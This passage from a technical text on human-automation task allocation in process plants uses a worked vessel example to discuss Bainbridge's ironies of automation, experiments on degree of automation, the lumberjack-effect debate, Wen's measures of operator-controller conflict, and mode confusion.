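4. For each remaining candidate, write down the conditions in which it is likely to fail, such as a stuck sensor, an alarm flood or a plant state outside the training data.
5. Name who would detect that failure, and from which instrument.
6. Work out what the other party would have to do on taking over, and check that it would have the time, the information and the practice to do it.
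7. Record who may change the allocation and how the other party finds out.

If the answer at step 5 or 6 is unsatisfactory, the designer can lower the level of automation at one stage, add an independent alarm, slow the process down, or have the plant shut down automatically.

An older method stops after roughly step 4. Designers used a list that Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951 to compare what people and machines do well, then gave each task to the better performer. Steps 5 and 6 address a weakness of this method, which is that a machine can be better at a task on almost every day of the year and still leave the operator unable to do it on the one day when the machine is not.

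### Three modes of working together

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three modes, each covering a whole arrangement between operators and AI instead of a single stage such as diagnosis. The framework draws on power grids, railways and air traffic control.

In AI-assisted full human control, the AI system is an advisory controller. It may gather and combine information and sometimes propose decisions, but the operator carries out every action.

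In joint human-AI decision-making, the operator and the AI controller can each observe, decide and act independently. Each has to know what the other is doing, when and how, so information must pass in both directions. On the vessel, the operator would need to see that the controller is about to open the valve, and the controller would need to be told the news about the downstream tank. Leyli-abadi and colleagues add that, for the two to learn from each other, the system may have to go back to giving advice that the operator can accept, reject or change.

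Full AI-based control still includes an operator. The AI system offers simple automatic functions, such as "keep this vessel below 1.3 m", and the operator combines them to do a larger job. When something fails, the system has to fall back to less automation and let the operator intervene in detail. This is demanding because the operator suddenly has to work inside functions that normally need no attention.

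The framework is a design proposal without experimental support, and its designers expect each industry to decide its own division of tasks. Their worked example is GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in the control room of a power transmission company. It proposes several plans for preventing overloaded lines within the next 24 hours and gives operators the advantages and disadvantages of each. It works only in the first mode, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues want enough evidence that it is reliable before anyone tries the others. The tool also has hours to work, so keeping people in charge of every action has little downside.

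### Fixed and changeable allocation

With fixed allocation, the same party always does the same task. Everybody knows who is responsible, and engineers can test a small number of arrangements thoroughly. But a division that suits a quiet night may leave one operator with too much to do during a start-up.

Adaptable allocation lets the operator change the division of work, for example by handing level control to the AI controller while dealing with a furnace. The operator stays in charge and can use knowledge that the controller lacks. But delegating adds a task, and the operator is most likely to need to delegate when there is least time to think about it. An operator who can hand over everything may do so and then lose track of the process.

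In adaptive allocation, the machine changes the division of tasks in response to a trigger, for which researchers have often used the operator's workload. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes an experiment in which the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting and the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting and an autopilot was in control. She also stresses that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, or they will have the same trouble as a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

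Time is often a more practical trigger for a process plant than workload, because instruments can measure it. For the vessel, a controller could continuously estimate

time to trip = 4 × (2.0 − h) ÷ surplus inflow

with h in metres and the surplus in cubic metres per second. While the result is above 900 s, the controller only recommends. At 900 s or less, it opens the valve itself.

The 900 s figure comes from the time budget. If the controller detects a rise at 1.05 m with 900 s left, the surplus is about 0.0042 cubic metres per second. If the operator then takes the assumed 330 s to respond to the advice, the level peaks just under the 1.4 m alarm. Any faster rise would set off the alarm before the advice could take effect.

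In the fast fault, 190 s remain at detection, so the controller acts at once. In the slow fault, 1,900 s remain, and the operator gets the advice. If the operator hasn't entered a command after 1,000 s, when the level is 1.55 m, the controller opens the valve.

With the wide spread of response times used earlier, the controller would have to step in like this in about 8 per cent of slow faults, which is more often than the 2.5 per cent of cases in which advice alone comes too late. But it would step in with 15 minutes to spare, so a slow response from the operator would no longer cause a trip. The drawback is that the controller will sometimes move the valve while the operator is still checking the advice.

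The rule also depends on accurate measurements. A stuck level sensor would show no surplus even if there were one, so the controller should calculate the surplus from the inlet and outlet flow meters and check it against the level trend.

### An allocation for the vessel

The following table applies the procedure to the vessel. "Controller" means a semi-autonomous controller that only gives advice while more than 900 s remain.

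| Task | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the level in normal running | PI loop | PI loop | Operator chooses the setpoint, PI loop the valve opening | PI loop |
| Stop a rise with more than 900 s left | Controller | Controller suggests a cause, operator checks it | Operator, after a recommendation | Operator |
| Stop a rise with 900 s or less left | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller |
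| Resolve a mismatch between level and flow readings | Controller flags it, operator gets a local reading | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Agree a lower inflow with the upstream unit | Operator | Operator | Both units' operators | Upstream operator |
| Shut the inlet at 2.0 m | Safety instrumented system | Safety instrumented system | Safety instrumented system | Safety instrumented system |
| Restart after a trip | Controller and operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

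The operator handles the mismatch between readings because the controller's information may be wrong. During a fast rise, though, a local reading would come too late, and only the trip acts quickly enough.

After a trip, the operator decides when to restart the vessel, because the cause may still be present. Engineers could automate the valve sequence, but somebody has to decide whether the problem is over, and that may depend on a repair or a conversation with staff at the upstream unit.

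The designer has the most freedom in the second row. A controller could do the whole task, and would do it faster in most slow faults. One reason to leave the choice to the operator is that the operator may have information the controller lacks, such as the phone call about the downstream tank. Another is the effect on operators of never making such choices.

### The hardest tasks and fading skill

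The table follows a common pattern, in which the controller and the PI loop do the work that engineers can specify in advance and the operator does most of the rest. In the classic paper warning about this pattern, Bainbridge argued that designers who see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and operators often get little support for doing them. They include taking over when the automation fails, which may be the hardest job in the plant.

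Taking over requires skill in moving the controls. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced process operators moved the plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Skilled operators gradually lose this ability without practice. An out-of-practice operator controlling the vessel might open the outlet too far, see the level fall, close it again too late, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections caused the swings. Operators usually take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill then than on an ordinary day.

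Diagnosis depends on knowledge that people build up by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. More than 40 years ago, she observed that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators, who now run the plants, would not have those skills.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has paid no attention to the vessel all night and gets an alarm two minutes before the trip has to decide with very little of that knowledge.

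Bainbridge had two objections to relying on operators to stay up to date by monitoring the controller. First, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Second, if a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

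Even the results can be misleading, because automatic control may hide a developing fault. Suppose the vessel's outlet valve starts at 50 per cent open, each further point passes an extra 0.0005 cubic metres per second, and a fault upstream makes the inflow grow by 0.0025 cubic metres per second every hour. The PI loop opens the valve by 5 points an hour to keep up. With the tuning given earlier, the level stays within 2 cm of the setpoint for ten hours, until the valve is fully open and the level starts to rise. An operator watching only the level would have seen a well-controlled vessel until then, and a semi-autonomous controller would have no valve travel left for a new disturbance. Bainbridge's remedy was to have the automatic system monitor unusual movements too. Here, an alarm could be set for when the valve passes 80 per cent, and it would sound after six hours.

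She also recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so she advised teaching general problem-solving strategies. Plants with the most reliable automation may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least experience on the job.

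Practice in hand control would be easy to arrange on the vessel, but somebody could leave the loop in manual afterwards, which is how the worked faults begin. Each practice period therefore needs a time limit and a clear reminder on the screen.

Advisory controllers have the same problem. Bainbridge expected operators who follow advice to react more slowly and less coherently than those who work out the actions themselves, and to get no practice in thinking about the plant. In the second row of the table, an operator who approves 50 correct recommendations has practised only approving them.

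Her paper draws on other people's studies and on cases, and reports no experiment of its own. In one of the cases, managers had to be present at night to stop the plant's operators from switching the process to manual. Strauch, in a later article that takes its main title, *Ironies of Automation*, from hers, credits her with predicting concerns about automation that went on to cause incidents and accidents. Strauch also regards Rasmussen's work on process operators as probably the strongest influence on her. Experiments are needed to show how large the effects are and which arrangements reduce them.

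### Experiments with different degrees of automation

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied a task from a nuclear plant's steam generator, where reactor heat turns water into steam. They started from a decision ladder, a map of the steps and states of knowledge between noticing a problem and acting on it, similar to Rasmussen and Goodstein's steps. They assigned different levels of automation to parts of the ladder, combined these into numbered schemes, and compared how operators performed with them in a simulation. The schemes with the best combined effectiveness were D7, which they call consensual operation, and D8, high automation.

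On that evidence, a designer might automate all of the vessel's second row, or have the controller act after the operator consents. But a combined result depends on the relative weight given to normal operation and failures, and the effects in the two cases can be opposite. Two experiments at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, examined the two cases separately.

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, report both. The participants ran a simulated chemical plant that heated water, mixed it with an invented chemical and supplied two customers. They had to keep seven quantities within limits, including tank levels, a temperature and two concentrations. There were four arrangements:

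- In manual, participants did everything themselves.
- In intermediate, the computer warned that a quantity was about to leave its range and proposed a solution, which it carried out if the participant confirmed.
- In adaptable, participants could hand over up to four sections of the plant, though some only in a set order.
- In automatic, the computer ran everything and participants could take back individual valves and pumps.

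The first experiment used 101 psychology students, who each spent about an hour on it. The researchers expected adaptable allocation to give the best combination of performance and situation awareness, but found no difference between it and the intermediate arrangement. They could not conclude much from this because the students had little training, the task needed constant adjustment, and many students lost control of the plant and never regained it.

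The second experiment used a simpler task, redesigned screens and 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Before the tests, each participant had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. They then used all four arrangements on each of four days. Sometimes a customer changed an order, which represented normal operation. At other times a pump stopped following its automatic control or slowly lost flow without any direct warning.

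| Arrangement | Time out of range, minute after an order change | Time out of range, minute after a fault | Shutdowns around order changes | Average shutdowns after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 s | 5.8 s | 9 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 s | 7.0 s | 3 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 s | 11.9 s | 4 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 s | 16.7 s | 1 | 0.13 |

The times after a fault were in almost the reverse order of those after an order change. When the computer did more, the plant ran better after an order change but worse after a fault. Adaptable allocation brought most of the benefit of full automation in normal operation, but also much of its disadvantage during faults. Participants liked it best, describing it as the least complex arrangement and the one that left them the most spare attention, but their preference would have been a poor guide to how they coped with a failing pump.

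The shutdown counts are weaker evidence. Only 17 shutdowns occurred around order changes in 508 trials, so a few chance shutdowns could have changed the ranking of the arrangements. There were more shutdowns after faults, but one participant had 23 in 29 trials, which must be close to half of the total. Le Blanc and colleagues also report averages without testing whether these differences are statistically significant.

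Part of the difference after faults came from the task. Participants in manual mode only had to adjust the failing pump, while those in automatic mode first had to take it out of automatic control. Operators in a real plant would face the same extra step, but this is a different problem from not knowing what the process is doing.

The researchers tried to measure that too, by freezing the screen and asking questions. Participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 on questions about recent events in manual mode and 5.73 in automatic. When asked which quantities were out of range, they did slightly worse in manual than in any other mode, perhaps because more quantities were out of range. Such small differences can hardly explain why the plant spent nearly three times as long out of range after a fault.

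Practice had an effect almost as large as the choice of arrangement. Average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 s on the first day to 8.1 s on the fourth. This fits Bainbridge's emphasis on practice, although the experiment was much too short to show skills fading over months.

The same figures show why a combined score can favour high automation. Going from manual to automatic cut the time out of range by 7.0 s after an order change but added 10.9 s after a fault. If one event in 100 is a fault, a second out of range after a fault would have to count about 64 times as much as any other before manual control scored better. That weight might be reasonable where a fault can lead to a release of flammable liquid, but it would be much too high where the worst result is a batch of poor product.

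### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers call the pattern in the Idaho results the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes things worse when it fails, partly because the operator has lost situation awareness.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues wrote, later defended it. Three of the meta-analysis's four authors wrote this defence with one new colleague. Because the experiments measured such different things, the meta-analysis ranked the arrangements in each result by degree of automation and by performance, counting only statistically significant differences, and calculated how well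 the two rankings matched. The measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if every increase in automation goes with better performance and −1 if every increase goes with worse performance.

The average was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance when people had to take over after a breakdown, −0.29 for situation awareness and −0.24 for subjective workload. Performance after a breakdown was worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it.

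The effect was stronger in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions, with an average of +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This result is the source of a common recommendation to keep people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments. Rankings also leave out the size of an effect, so a small but significant difference counts as much as a very large one.

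Nearly all the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. More automation improved normal performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no clear difference in the other two. They concluded that the effect might hold for tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex plants had little reason to rely on it.

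*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, in which licensed nuclear crews worked through realistic procedures on a full-scale plant simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual. During the work, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault.

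*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, gives the statistics and dates the experiment to 2002. The rise in situation awareness was large but only just significant (p = 0.05). With more automation, operators reported more difficulty from being out of the loop. This result did fit the lumberjack effect, and it was much clearer statistically.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to treating this as a refutation of the lumberjack effect. The most important is that the relief valve broke while the procedure system went on working correctly. The lumberjack effect is about people who have to manage after their own aid stops working or misleads them, and a working aid could well help a crew to handle a broken valve.

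They also rejected the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant measurements were in the situation. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and a well-trained operator could answer some of the questions from general knowledge. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure, arguing that it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. Those results show that it measures something, but not that it measures how well operators follow a changing process.

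Another objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own reports, which bore directly on the question. Opinions are weaker evidence than performance, as the participants' preference in Idaho illustrates, but a finding of no effect is less convincing when the operators say they felt one.

The experiment also had only eight crews. With that number, a simple comparison of two arrangements has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, so a moderate harm could easily have gone unnoticed. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that similar experiments at the laboratory had found the effects they expected. This is reassuring about the method in general but doesn't give the power of this test.

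Finally, Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment measured performance only during failures, but the lumberjack effect is a trade-off between performance in normal operation and performance during failures.

Their wider case rests on more than this one experiment. At a French simulator, automated procedures made normal work more efficient and had no effect on failures, situation awareness or workload, though most participants were engineers working alone. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Experts examined 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop, but did not find the loss of performance they had expected.

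Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation describe real plants. They took six scenarios that experts had classified as high or low in automation and tried to reproduce the classification from the number of controllers, protective devices and automatic sequences in use and how long each was active. Depending on the formula, they could put almost any scenario in either class. They also cite several airlines that wrote fixed levels into their rules for pilots and later dropped the levels, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that form no single scale. The same difficulty arises with the two vessel arrangements that cannot be ranked. It is a good reason not to predict performance from a level number, but a designer can still use the four stages as a checklist of who does what.

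The argument later turned to what counts as an automation failure. In 2023 Jamieson and Skraaning proposed 13 kinds, including programming errors, broken hardware, false sensor inputs, unexpected interactions between automatic systems, and mistakes by operators and organisations. A critic replied that the list mixed causes with effects, put too much blame on operators, and lacked evidence that people respond differently to the different kinds. However, the critic agreed with them that a fault like the one in the relief valve represents many real automation failures.

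The same critic supported the other four objections and added new ones. All of the test scenarios involved a valve stuck open, so crews may have expected one after the first. The crews also had no other work to distract them from the procedure. For evidence from outside the laboratory, the critic cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58 per cent of which involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. The review shows that this can happen to experienced professionals, but it covers only flights that went wrong, so it cannot show how often it happens or whether less automation would have led to fewer accidents.

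The two sides are largely describing different events. If the vessel's outlet valve jams while an advisory controller is working properly, the experiment with licensed crews gives some reason to think that a good aid will not make the operator worse at dealing with the jam. But the experiment did not test anything like a controller that misdiagnoses a faulty level sensor as an inflow problem and recommends opening a valve that should stay as it is. The evidence that operators cope worse with such failures when they have left the choice to the machine comes mainly from students and simple simulations, but no strong evidence contradicts it.

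In the slow fault, leaving the choice with the operator protects against a wrong diagnosis by the controller and adds little risk, because the controller can still step in if the operator is late. The fast fault does not allow this protection, because the controller has to choose and act before anyone could check its diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the vessel depends on the independent trip.

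## How operator and controller come to act against each other

In the slow fault, the vessel's operator has 1,000 s to act on the controller's advice before the controller itself opens the outlet valve. An operator who takes almost that long may enter the command just after the controller has acted, and the valve then opens twice as far as it should. The operator and controller can also move the valve in opposite directions, as they do after the phone call about the downstream tank.

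### Observation, interpretation and action

He Wen, Faisal Khan and colleagues have developed a theory of these conflicts for process plants. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) defines a conflict as a difference between the operator and the AI system in how they observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. "AI" here includes any system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator, so the vessel's PI loop qualifies.

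On the vessel, the three kinds of conflict might look like this:

- **Observation:** the level transmitter, which sends the controller its reading, shows 1.0 m, while the operator reads 1.3 m on a gauge beside the vessel.
- **Interpretation:** both have a reading of 1.2 m and rising, but the controller diagnoses a surplus inflow and the operator suspects that the outlet valve is sticking.
- **Action:** one opens the outlet valve while the other closes it.

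A typical conflict passes through all three stages, because different readings lead to different diagnoses and then to different actions. A conflict can also start at the diagnosis, even when the readings agree, or at the action. The actions of the operator and controller change the next measurements, so one conflict can start another. A conflict can also end early, for example if the operator finds and repairs the faulty transmitter before anyone moves a valve.

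Wen lists four causes of conflict: sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage. The phone call about the downstream tank fits none of them, because nothing is broken and nobody has made a mistake. A classification from aviation research, in *What the heck is it doing?* by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, fits it better. The paper distinguishes logical conflicts, in which the goals contradict each other; physical conflicts, in which the two sides compete for a limited resource; and knowledge conflicts, in which the goals agree but the information differs. The phone call begins as a knowledge conflict and becomes a logical one, because the operator now wants less flow through the valve while the controller is still trying to lower the level.

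### When the transmitter reads 0.3 m low

Suppose the transmitter has drifted until it reads 0.3 m low. The PI loop is in automatic and holds the reading at 1.0 m, so the true level is 1.3 m. The operator sees this on the gauge and opens the outlet valve by a further 10 points. In this installation, the control system adds the operator's correction to the loop's output, which starts at 50 per cent.

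With the tuning and valve size used earlier, and ignoring the valve's delay, the true level falls to about 1.15 m in five minutes. By then the transmitter reads 0.85 m, and the loop has been closing the valve to raise the reading. After about 27 minutes, the loop's integral part has cancelled the operator's correction, although the correction is still in force. The true level has returned to within 1 cm of 1.3 m, and the valve is back at 50 per cent.

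The operator may conclude that 10 points was too little and add more. If each correction is made only after the level has recovered from the last one, the sequence is as follows.

| Operator's total correction | Loop's output | Valve opening | True level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 1.3 m |
| 10 points | 40% | 50% | 1.3 m |
| 40 points | 10% | 50% | 1.3 m |
| 50 points | 0% | 50% | about 1.15 m |
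| 60 points | 0% | 60% | falls until the vessel is empty |

The first four corrections have no lasting effect. The fifth drives the loop's output to zero, and the level stays where it is at that moment. The loop cannot close the valve any further, so the sixth correction has its full effect and would empty the vessel in about 15 minutes. An operator who has learned from four attempts that 10 points makes little difference is poorly prepared for this.

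The safer temporary response is to lower the setpoint to 0.7 m, which brings the true level to 1.0 m, and have somebody repair the transmitter. Until it is repaired, a high-level alarm that uses the same transmitter would sound only at a true level of 1.7 m, which halves the volume left before the trip.

*Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* (Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy, 2015) describes an accident of this type at a French chemical plant on 3 March 2005. One of two instruments measuring gas pressure at a furnace outlet was badly calibrated, and the control system closed the valve that drew the gas away. In ten minutes, 0.6 tonnes of hydrogen chloride escaped. The plant had no alarm on the pressure and no means of comparing the two readings. An employee who lived next to the site reported the cloud. Afterwards the plant installed an alarm on the difference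 between the two readings. The same remedy on the vessel would require a second level transmitter, because the control system cannot read a gauge that only a person looks at.

### When both correct the same surplus

The operator and controller can also overcorrect when each makes a correction that would be right on its own. In the slow fault, where the loop is in manual, opening the outlet valve by 4 points cancels the surplus inflow of 0.002 cubic metres per second. If the controller opens the valve by 4 points and the operator follows the advice and opens it another 4, the outflow exceeds the inflow by 0.002 cubic metres per second. The level then falls at 3 cm a minute, as fast as it had been rising.

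This looks like a recovery at first. If both act when the level is 1.55 m, it takes about 18 minutes to fall to the setpoint, and neither has an obvious reason to intervene during that time. It then keeps falling and would empty the vessel in another 33 minutes. If both notice the fall and each corrects it in full, the level starts rising again at the original speed.

If the controller corrects a fraction a of the imbalance and the operator a fraction b, what remains is

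remaining imbalance = (1 − a − b) × original imbalance

When the operator and the controller both correct the full imbalance, it changes sign and stays the same size. If one corrects all of it and the other corrects half, it changes sign but halves each time, and the swings die out. If the upstream unit also cuts its flow by 0.002 after the operator phones, the three full corrections together turn the imbalance into −2 times the original, and each further round doubles its size. Having more people and controllers correct the same imbalance can therefore make the level less stable, even if each calculates correctly.

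### Putting numbers on a difference

Wen measures the three kinds of conflict by subtraction:

observation difference = x_A − x_H

interpretation difference = y_A − y_H

action difference = u_A − u_H

where A stands for the AI system and H for the human. With the faulty transmitter, the observation difference is −0.3 m. After the first correction, the operator has added 10 points and the loop has taken away 10, so the action difference is −20 points.

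In the doubled correction, the operator and the controller each add 4 points, so the action difference is zero and indicates no conflict, even though the vessel is draining toward empty. A monitoring system would therefore also have to compare the sum of the two moves with the correction required by the flows.

For several quantities, Wen combines their differences into a distance d, the square root of the sum of their squares. The value of d depends heavily on the units. A level difference of 0.3 m and a temperature difference of 5 K give a distance of 5.01, almost all from the temperature. If the level is measured in centimetres, the same differences give 30.4, almost all from the level.

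Interpretations are harder to subtract. Wen treats each one as a list of probabilities for the possible causes and compares the lists by cross-entropy, a measure from machine learning. If the controller gives cause i the probability p_i and the operator gives it q_i, the cross-entropy is

d = −Σ p_i × ln q_i

Suppose a rising level could be caused by a surplus inflow, a sticking outlet valve or a faulty sensor. The controller gives these causes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the operator gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is then 1.89. If the operator agreed with the controller exactly, it would still be 0.80, because cross-entropy also counts the uncertainty they share. It is zero only when both are certain of the same cause. Subtracting the 0.80 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero whenever they agree and is therefore the better measure of disagreement.

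### A simulated separator and a simulated reactor

Wen's doctoral thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (2023), applies these measures to simulated equipment. One case is a 1 m high tank that separates oil from gas. A controller reads the oil level from a pressure transmitter, an operator reads it from a tube gauge, and both can move the inlet valve. Wen simulated three conflicts in turn.

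In one case, sand made the transmitter read high while the true level stayed normal. The operator flushed the sensor, and the valve did not move. In another case, the operator's and controller's readings both fell, but by different amounts. The controller opened the valve, the operator tried to stop it from opening too far, and the conflict ended when the operator reset the transmitter. In the last case, the controller's reading rose while the operator's fell, so the controller closed the inlet as the operator opened it. The two began working against each other at 2,060 s. The valve failed and opened fully at 2,500 s, and the tank overflowed 20 s later.

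Wen attributes the valve failure to the conflict, but the tank equations describe flow and level, not valve wear, so Wen seems to have written the failure into the scenario. The simulation illustrates how a conflict might end in a spill but provides no evidence that conflicts break valves. Wen also concludes that the operator had too little time to respond effectively, but 440 s passed between the alarm and the valve failure, about twice the 210 s that the vessel's operator was assumed to need to check and approve advice.

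In the other case, a predictive controller holds a chemical in a stirred reactor at a set concentration by changing the coolant temperature, which is normally 299 K and can range from 276 to 322 K. Wen simulated five cyberattacks, each starting at 200 s.

When the attacker added a growing error to the controller's output, the controller compensated by lowering its command. The concentration stayed normal until 430 s, when the command reached 276 K. After that the controller could not compensate any further, and the reactor warmed from 373 K to about 384 K. An operator watching only the concentration would have had no warning for almost four minutes. The PI loop hides a growing inflow in the same way until its valve is fully open.

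False sensor readings also drove the coolant to a limit, at 520 s. When the attacker changed the concentration setpoint from 2 to 2.5, the controller tracked the new setpoint and reversed the operator's attempts to correct the coolant. Blocking or delaying the controller's signals disturbed the process immediately.

Both studies assumed how the operator would behave, and no person took part in either. In the separator, a simple proportional controller stood in for the operator. In the reactor, Wen assumed that the operator would observe and do whatever the controller would have done without the attack.

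### Testing the risk formula

In the shorter paper, Wen multiplies the probability of a conflict by its severity:

R = P × S, with S = e^d − 1

For the faulty transmitter on the vessel, d is 0.3 m and the severity is 0.35. In centimetres, d is 30 and the severity is about 10 trillion (10¹³), although nothing about the vessel has changed. The formula therefore has to use the distance divided by some fixed length.

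The severity also depends on the length used as the divisor. Dividing by the normal scatter of the readings, say 1 cm, gives 30 again and the same enormous result. Dividing by the distance left before the trip would make more sense for safety. At a true level of 1.3 m, that distance is 0.7 m and the severity is 0.54. At 1.7 m, the distance is only 0.3 m, and the same transmitter error has a severity of 1.72.

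The thesis handles units differently in each study. For the separator, Wen divides the difference by the standard deviation σ of the readings and counts a conflict only when the difference exceeds σ. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the formulas come to nearly

P = 1 − [1 − Φ(d/σ)] ÷ [1 − Φ(1)]

S = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10)

The units cancel, and the severity stays between 0 and 1. However, the severity now depends only on the probability and doesn't account for consequences, so a given difference scores the same whether the tank is half full or about to overflow. The result also depends on how noisy the readings are. A difference of 3 cm has a risk of 0.38 if σ is 1 cm and zero if σ is 3 cm. P measures how unlikely ordinary noise is to produce such a difference, which is a useful test for a faulty sensor but is not the probability that two parties will act against each other.

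For the reactor, severity is the square of the coolant's distance from 299 K. It is measured in squared kelvins, up to a maximum of 529, so it cannot be compared with the separator's scale of 0 to 1. Wen proposes that the operator should suspect a cyberattack rather than an ordinary fault once risk exceeds half its maximum, a level the simulation reached at 458 s. The units do not affect this rule. More seriously, the formula uses only the coolant temperature, so it cannot distinguish an attack from a fault. A fouled heat exchanger that forced the controller towards its limit would produce the same score, and the operator might disconnect the network when the exchanger needed cleaning.

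The interpretation study divides the cross-entropy by a maximum value, which Wen gives as 36.04 for one possible interpretation, 18.02 for two and 0.04 for a thousand. In theory, the cross-entropy between two opposite certainties is infinite. But 36.04 matches what a computer returns if it replaces zero with 2⁻⁵², the rounding limit of its usual arithmetic, and the other values are 36.04 divided by the number of interpretations. The software and the number of interpretations therefore determine the scale. Wen also chose a very steep probability curve, on which a distance of one millionth of the maximum gives a probability of 0.5. At the moment Wen examined in detail, the distance was 0.000023 against a maximum of 0.36, yet the calculated risk was 1.52, three times the threshold for action.

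No version solves the problem of measuring the operator's side. The separator study treats an operator who does nothing as having chosen the normal valve position, but that operator may agree with the controller, be busy elsewhere or not have noticed anything. Wen acknowledges that the human decision process is a black box and that translating it into process variables is debatable. A plant can still use the observation difference where two instruments measure the same quantity, but it should not use the risk figures to decide whether an arrangement is safe.

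In *Human-machine plan conflict and conflict resolution in a visual search task* (2025), participants reported a higher mental load, performed worse and rated an automated aid lower when its plan conflicted with theirs. The study was not done in a plant, but if its findings apply to operators, a conflict slows them down when they have an extra problem to solve.

### What accident records add

According to the thesis, such conflicts have triggered numerous catastrophes in recent years, but French accident records suggest a less dramatic pattern. The Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy examined 325 industrial accidents up to 2012 that involved automatic control. The control system or its supervision had failed in 275 of them, and an operator's monitoring error was a direct cause in 173 of those.

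In about 70 per cent of the monitoring errors, the operator reacted late or not at all. Half were errors of perception, and nearly 80 per cent of these happened because the operator could not get the measurements needed, often because nobody had planned to monitor them. More than a quarter were errors of interpretation, and false readings caused fewer than a tenth of those.

These figures suggest that operators more often fail to act because they lack information than work against the controller over a valve setting. But the review has no category for operator and controller acting against each other, so it provides no rate for such conflicts. The ministry also warns that the database was not designed for reliability statistics and that some industries report more fully than others. Most of the accidents happened before there were controllers that choose their own actions.

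### Mode confusion

A controller's mode, such as automatic or manual, determines how it responds to a measurement or a command. Mode confusion arises when the operator is wrong about the mode and so takes an unsuitable action or none. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, trace it to inaccurate mental models and expect it to become more likely as systems grow more complex. On the vessel, an operator might rely on a loop that is still in manual.

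Pizziol and colleagues analysed two real aviation cases and reported no accident in either. In one, the pilot of an MD-88 airliner set a target altitude, and the autopilot armed a function to level off there. Close to the target, the autopilot began levelling off and therefore disarmed the function. The pilot then selected a different climb mode, which cancelled the levelling off, and the aircraft climbed through the target. Each mode change was permitted, but together they removed the only instruction to stop climbing.

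In the other case, a safety pilot took manual control of an experimental helicopter drone in July 2011 because it had begun to rain. While flying by hand, the pilot happened to pass over the first waypoint. The software had no information about the change to manual control, so it recorded the waypoint as reached and moved on to the next phase of the mission. When the rain stopped and the pilot returned control, the drone headed for the second waypoint. The team had expected it to resume the first phase, so they thought it had malfunctioned.

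Something similar could happen in a plant if an automatic start-up sequence tracks its steps by level or temperature. An operator who takes over and manually brings the plant past one of those values may return control to a sequence that has already moved to a later step. Pizziol and colleagues use the term "hidden transition" for a change that one party cannot see. They warn that a person may not notice or understand such a change even when it is displayed.

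Controllers can be wrong about modes too. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), which tests an AI supervisor above the ordinary loops of a simulated chemical plant, notes that plants often leave advanced loops in manual. A supervisor that treats a manual loop as automatic may change its setpoint, detect no effect, and change it again. If an operator then returns the loop to automatic, the valve responds to all the accumulated changes at once.

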